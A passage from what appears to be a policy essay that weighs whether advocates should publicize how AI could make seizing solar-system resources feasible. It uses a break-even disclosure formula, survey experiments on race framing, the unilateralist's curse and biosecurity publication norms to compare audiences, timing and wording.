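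The public becomes more important when restraint requires greater sacrifices. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which has never approved the Law of the Sea Convention, and a moratorium would have to survive several changes of government. Voters may also be the only people able to stop their government from siding with a company that promises their country most of the solar system. At a guess, a few hundred well-placed people would be enough for perhaps three-quarters of what publicity could achieve in the next few years. Over decades, the public probably matters much more, because officials who signed an agreement quietly can abandon it without attracting much attention.

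## Choosing what to say, to whom and when

An advocate who can get most of the early benefits by persuading a few hundred people may not need a public campaign yet. But private messages can also start a race, and silence leaves officials to learn from SpaceX how valuable space could be. The advocate has to compare how much each option would help an agreement with how much it would encourage a race.

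### A break-even test

Speaking does more good than harm if

*a* × *B* > *r* × (1 − *k*) × *H*

On the left, *a* is how much speaking raises the chance of a restraint agreement that holds, and *B* is the value of that agreement. On the right, *r* is how much speaking raises the chance of a race if the message is news to its audience, *k* is the chance that the audience would have learned it anyway, and *H* is the harm a race would do.

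Suppose, purely for illustration, that speaking adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an agreement and, if it is news, 5 points to the chance of a race. Suppose also that a race would do as much harm as an agreement would do good. Speaking then pays only if 2 is more than 5 × (1 − *k*), so *k* has to be above 60 percent. Changing one number at a time moves this threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Speaking pays if *k* is above |
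|---|---|
| No change | 60% |
| Speaking adds 1 point to the chance of an agreement | 80% |
| Speaking adds 4 points to the chance of an agreement | 20% |
| A race is twice as bad as an agreement is good | 80% |
| Speaking adds only 2 points to the chance of a race | 0% |

The answer depends only on the ratios of *a* to *r* and of *B* to *H*. This helps because nobody can tell whether an article adds 2 or 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a treaty, but people can argue sensibly about whether it would help an agreement more than a race.

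*k* is the easiest input to estimate, at close to 100 percent for Musk and much lower for the American government. But an official can read about the prize without taking it seriously, as the FCC's staff apparently did, so *k* should be the chance that the audience would have come to take the idea seriously about as soon without the message. The formula also omits one kind of harm. After a public message, each government knows that its rival has heard it too, which could make both more nervous even if neither learns anything new about space.

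The least certain inputs are *r* and the ratio of *H* to *B*. The histories of the seabed and AI suggest how a message could backfire, but they don't provide a number for *r*. Someone who would rather see a race than let one power take everything unopposed might even make *H* negative. The value of *a* could also be negative if a campaign rouses opponents of restraint before it finds supporters. The L-5 Society's fight against the Moon Agreement is a warning of this. If *a* is negative and a race would be harmful, no value of *k* justifies speaking.

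### What to put in the message

The argument about the cosmic stakes has four parts that an advocate can include or leave out: the size of the prize, how quickly AI could bring it within reach, the first-mover advantage, and the method of building an industry in space.

The size of the resources in space is the safest part to publicize, since it is ordinary astronomy, but enthusiasm about benefits can still weaken support for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Solar collectors in space are a different subject, but an advocate who says much more about abundance than about restraint might get a similar result.

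Claims about speed can concern when large-scale industry in space could begin or how fast it would then double, and the two are easy to confuse. Governments need to hear about the start date because they mostly assume it is centuries away. The doubling time determines how much advantage a head start gives. An advocate can give a rough range of start dates, with its uncertainty, and share doubling times only with people who need them to draft or monitor an agreement.

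The claim that whoever moves first could gain a lasting lead does the most to make holding back look foolish. It is hard to leave out, because there is less reason to agree early if nobody can gain such a lead. But the advocate can state it with its conditions, and add that other countries would probably resist a grab and that even a small share of the Sun's output would be plenty. If an official asks directly whether going first would bring an advantage, the advocate should give the same conditional answer, because denying any advantage would be dishonest and the official could check the arithmetic.

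People can argue for restraint without giving details of method, such as which bottleneck to solve first or how to arrange the collectors. Those details would be useful both to builders and to the analysts who have to recognise an early attempt, so anyone who has worked them out can share them with those analysts privately.

### How people respond to talk of a race

Survey experiments offer some evidence on wording. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019 by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes an experiment in which Americans read one of three short news articles or none. The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

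Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and, separately, that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. None of the articles raised support for cooperation much.

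That is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to warn about a race, but the article quoting Hawking gave much the same warning and had no clear effect. The messenger, the wording or chance could explain the difference. The experiment also couldn't show what happens when people first hear the word "race", because all participants, including those given no article, had just read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

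One experiment, *Space Funding and Geopolitical Competition* (Fehrler, Hornuf and Vrankar, 2025), did cover space. It surveyed 2,135 people in the nine most important spacefaring nations. People who learned the size of their own country's space budget became more willing to increase it. But people who learned that a rival was spending heavily became significantly less supportive of their own country's budget, the opposite of what a politician warning about China would expect. The plan for the experiment, *The Public Economics of Space Exploration* (2023), called for only 47 people per group in each country, so the overall result deserves more weight than the result for any single country.

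Polls can give the opposite impression. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American voters in which only 18 percent thought the government spends too little on space, but 76 percent agreed that the United States can't let countries like China or Russia surpass it in space, even if that means spending more. The firm claims in its summary that a competition lens "dramatically increases support" for space spending, but it compared two different questions instead of randomly assigning people to different messages. The second question was also a patriotic statement with no alternative to choose, and people tend to agree with those.

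Voters can sound just as committed to caution. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. But many people seem to want both safety and the lead. In the GovAI experiment, support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (−0.05).

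Fear of a technology doesn't reliably make people want less of it, either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found to the researchers' surprise that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. Knowing more about AI may not reduce people's desire for their country to lead in it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which covered 2,000 people, found that those who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership in AI, though they were no more worried about Chinese leadership. These are correlations, so they don't show that learning about AI or its dangers changed anyone's mind.

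None of these experiments asked about a restraint agreement in space. They also all surveyed the public, although officials and founders are the people most able to start a race. An advocate could test support for a restraint agreement fairly cheaply. Different groups could read about the size of the prize alone, the prize with the first-mover claim, or the prize with a proposal for sharing it, then answer questions about both a restraint agreement and a programme to get there first. About 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference. Former officials would be harder to recruit, but even a dozen interviews with them might reveal wording that sounds like a call to race.

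### Choosing an audience

The table applies the test to five options, assuming that a race would do as much harm as an agreement would do good. The numbers are guesses, meant to show how the options could differ.

| Option | Added chance of an agreement | Added chance of a race, if news | Worth it if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | – |
| Private briefing for one government | 0.5 points | 2 points | 75% |
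| Persuading space lawyers | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0% |
| Public argument for sharing | 2 points | 4 points | 50% |
| Public argument about going first | 1 point | 8 points | 88% |

The other options are scored relative to silence, so its zeros don't mean it is safe. Even if others stay silent, SpaceX will presumably keep describing the prize to investors and regulators.

A private briefing can still start a weapons programme. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He at first vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, credit this disclosure with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later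 left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

Briefing only Washington about space could produce the same mixture of secrecy and fear of a rival. Giving American and Chinese officials the same document at about the same time would be safer, since neither government could think it had found a secret advantage. But this is difficult to arrange, and an adviser who tried could lose the trust of both.

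In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose starting with the comparatively small community of space governance experts and convincing them how much AI would change the outlook for settling space. These experts can draft clauses and spot loopholes, but they have no means of racing for space themselves. The main drawback is that they don't decide whether an agreement is made, so someone who doubts their influence should expect convincing them to add much less to its chances. Even then, the risk of provoking a race is small enough that this seems a sensible place to begin.

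A public argument for sharing space would start with more support than the race rhetoric suggests. When Global Strategy Group asked voters who should own what in space, only 18 percent chose letting countries and companies own whatever territory and resources they claim first. Forty-one percent wanted nobody to own territory or control resources, and 40 percent would allow control of extracted resources but no ownership of territory. The last group is the one to persuade, because letting companies keep what they extract does little to stop one from taking an asteroid apart.

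The messenger probably matters too. Tilley (2025) found in *The Effect of Military Incentives on Civil Space Development* that Americans trust civilian leaders in space far more than military ones. A retired general would get more attention at the Pentagon, but might make the same proposal sound like a defence plan.

Arguing about who goes first is the quickest way to get attention in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. But such arguments rarely lead to restraint, and this one would also reach China. In a survey described in China Focus' *Public Opinion and China’s Space Ambitions*, 85 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that a space race with the United States was inevitable. Chinese leaders could use an American article about seizing the Sun to justify their own programme. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua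 University warns that describing AI as a race risks deepening mistrust between the two countries.

An advocate can pursue these options in sequence, starting with lawyers, using their criticism to improve the proposal, then taking it to both governments, and only then arguing for it in public. The reverse order is much harder because an advocate can't undo the publicity from a famous article.

### Speaking now or later

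The 2019 asteroid poster argued that its points would be more dangerous if published later, when space technology would be more mature and established space forces and industries would fight regulation. That prediction looks fairly good so far. The United States created its Space Force in December 2019, and SpaceX now has public shareholders and a licence for a million satellites. But there is no asteroid mining industry yet, so the strongest opponents of limits on such mining may not exist.

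There is also a case for waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to leave some problems for advanced AI to solve. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, will look rather pointless if AI is soon much better at it. AI might also design a fairer way to divide the solar system than anyone can today. Waiting would give researchers time to correct their estimates, and officials may be more willing to listen once they have seen robots building robots. An advocate who speaks too early could lose credibility by making claims that sound like science fiction.

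MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless include space governance among the problems to work on now, because some opportunities will close before advanced AI can help. Officials serve for years, so those in power when the subject becomes urgent may have to rely on what they already know. Little is lost if the preparation turns out to be unnecessary. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison fits quiet legal work better than publicity, which, unlike buying insurance, could make the harm more likely.

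The break-even test shows what waiting would have to achieve. If *k* is 65 percent in the original example, speaking now adds 2 points to the chance of an agreement and 1.75 points to the chance of a race, for a net gain of 0.25 points. If waiting five years raised *k* to 85 percent, the added chance of a race would fall to 0.75 points. But if opposition from industry halved the added chance of an agreement to 1 point in that time, the net gain would still be 0.25 points.

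The poster team's argument suggests that *r* would also rise, because companies with mature technology could act on the news at once. If *r* doubled to 10 points, speaking after five years would add 1.5 points to the chance of a race but only 1 point to the chance of an agreement. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the audience is learning about the prize faster than it is gaining the power and motive to seize it.

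An advocate can also delay only the riskiest parts. The legal work could start now, while a public campaign waits for an event chosen in advance, such as the opening of treaty negotiations or the first factory that can build most of its own machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar trigger for recognising an intelligence explosion, which is when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Choosing the event early makes it harder to keep postponing an awkward decision, or to rush to publish before a rival researcher does.

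### When anyone can speak

An advocate who decides to stay quiet can't make others do the same. Bostrom and colleagues put a formula to this problem, the unilateralist's curse that Harack's questioner raised about the asteroid poster. Suppose that speaking would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has an independent chance *p* of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one of them speaks is

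1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publicize the stakes, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will do so. With twenty groups, the chance is 88 percent. This can happen even if no group is selfish or unusually careless.

In practice, groups don't judge independently, because people who work on space governance read the same papers and often know one another. Their shared opinions make it less likely that at least one group gets it wrong, but more likely that they all do.

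The curse can also mislead anyone using the break-even test. If nine other groups each have a 10 percent chance of speaking, there is a 61 percent chance that the audience will hear from at least one of them. That is just above the 60 percent threshold in the original example, so an advocate might see no reason to hold back. But if all ten groups reason this way, they will all speak, each because the others might. An advocate can avoid this by leaving like-minded groups out of *k* and counting only what the audience would learn from companies, its own analysts or AI.

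Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can start by sharing their reasoning, though discussing a dangerous idea may itself leak it. They can also require stronger evidence before acting. Someone who is alone in favouring action should suspect that their estimate of its value is too high. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but each of four people should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Finally, they can let the group or an existing institution decide, even if they still disagree with it.

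*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it. People who ignored a consensus have exposed plenty of wrongdoing, and researchers in a small field who already worry about sounding strange might agree to stay silent for bad reasons. The curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can spoil something good. For example, a researcher who published a draft too soon could ruin a quiet effort to get a clause into a treaty. Conformity is probably most useful for the first-mover claim and details of method, where a mistake would be hard to undo, and least useful for a modest proposal about sharing that others have already made in public.

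### Borrowing from biosecurity

Biologists had to decide what to publish before people who study space governance did. In the early 2000s, some people worried that two published studies could help someone develop biological weapons. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) recounts how a group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish it.

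Reviewers can also separate conclusions from methods. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams of bird flu researchers to publish their main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board changed its mind the following March, after the teams revised their papers, and both papers came out in full. The episode shows how hard it is to keep part of a paper secret once people know that part exists. Stone had a similar problem when he announced he was withholding a model of how to build a Dyson swarm.

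Space governance has no such gatekeeper, because much of the discussion takes place in blog posts, forum comments and podcasts. An author can still imitate the screening by showing a draft to three or four people, including someone who tends to oppose publication, someone who has worked in a defence ministry and someone who knows how readers in Beijing would take it. The poster team did something like this when it consulted people who would hold it to account. Reviewers should see the draft while the author can still drop a section, and should know whether they are giving advice or have a veto.

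A reviewer of an essay on space has to judge whether it would make a government feel that it was falling behind, which is a vaguer question than a journal editor's question of whether a biology method would help someone make a weapon. Reviewers will often disagree about the answer, so their approval is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a biology paper. They may be most useful for catching careless sentences, such as a line about inheriting the Sun.

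### Signs that a message is backfiring

The debate over AI has already produced examples of what to watch for. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, published a paper arguing that China benefits from slowing everyone else's AI while trying to speed up its own. The paper predicts that the United States would obey any treaty and China would break it, as it says Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Advocates of restraint in space should worry if similar papers begin to present calls for sharing as a Chinese trick, or cite the size of the prize as a reason to hurry.

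Politicians may use the argument in the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. If he or others made the same case against limits on asteroid mining and quoted an advocate's figures, the advocate's message would be helping opponents of those limits.

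Some signs would be less obvious. Tilley argues that states can develop military technology through civilian space agencies while presenting the work as peaceful science, so a change of plan might first appear in a civilian budget. The response should depend on the sign:

| Sign | What an advocate can do |
|---|---|
| Strategy papers cite the prize as a reason for haste | Reply with the conditions on the first-mover claim and the likely response of rivals |
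| Press coverage repeats the prize but omits the proposal | Lead with the proposal, and stop giving interviews that are only about the prize |
| Officials in one country cite the message as proof of another's plans | Ask experts from both countries to endorse the same terms in public |
| A founder gives the message as a reason to start a company | Press for a limit on how much one owner may take |
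| Budgets for automated mining or launch denial rise, with rivals as the reason | Move the effort to inspection and early warning |

The advocate can't withdraw a message that has spread, and suddenly going quiet would leave its interpretation to people who want a race. Correcting the message is usually better, as long as the correction doesn't keep repeating the claim that did the damage. If the trouble comes from a single phrase or number, the advocate can drop it and ask allies to do the same.

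Most of these signs could appear even if no advocate spoke. American strategists were talking about dominance in space long before anyone warned them about Dyson swarms, and it is unclear whether Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission that called for an AI Manhattan Project. Before speaking, an advocate should record how often the Sun's energy, self-replicating industry or being first already come up in strategy papers and hearings. Later mentions that borrow the advocate's figures or phrases would be much better evidence of backfire than a general rise in talk about a race. Deciding beforehand how many such mentions would justify pausing the campaign also helps, because people who have spent years on a message are not good judges of whether it is failing.
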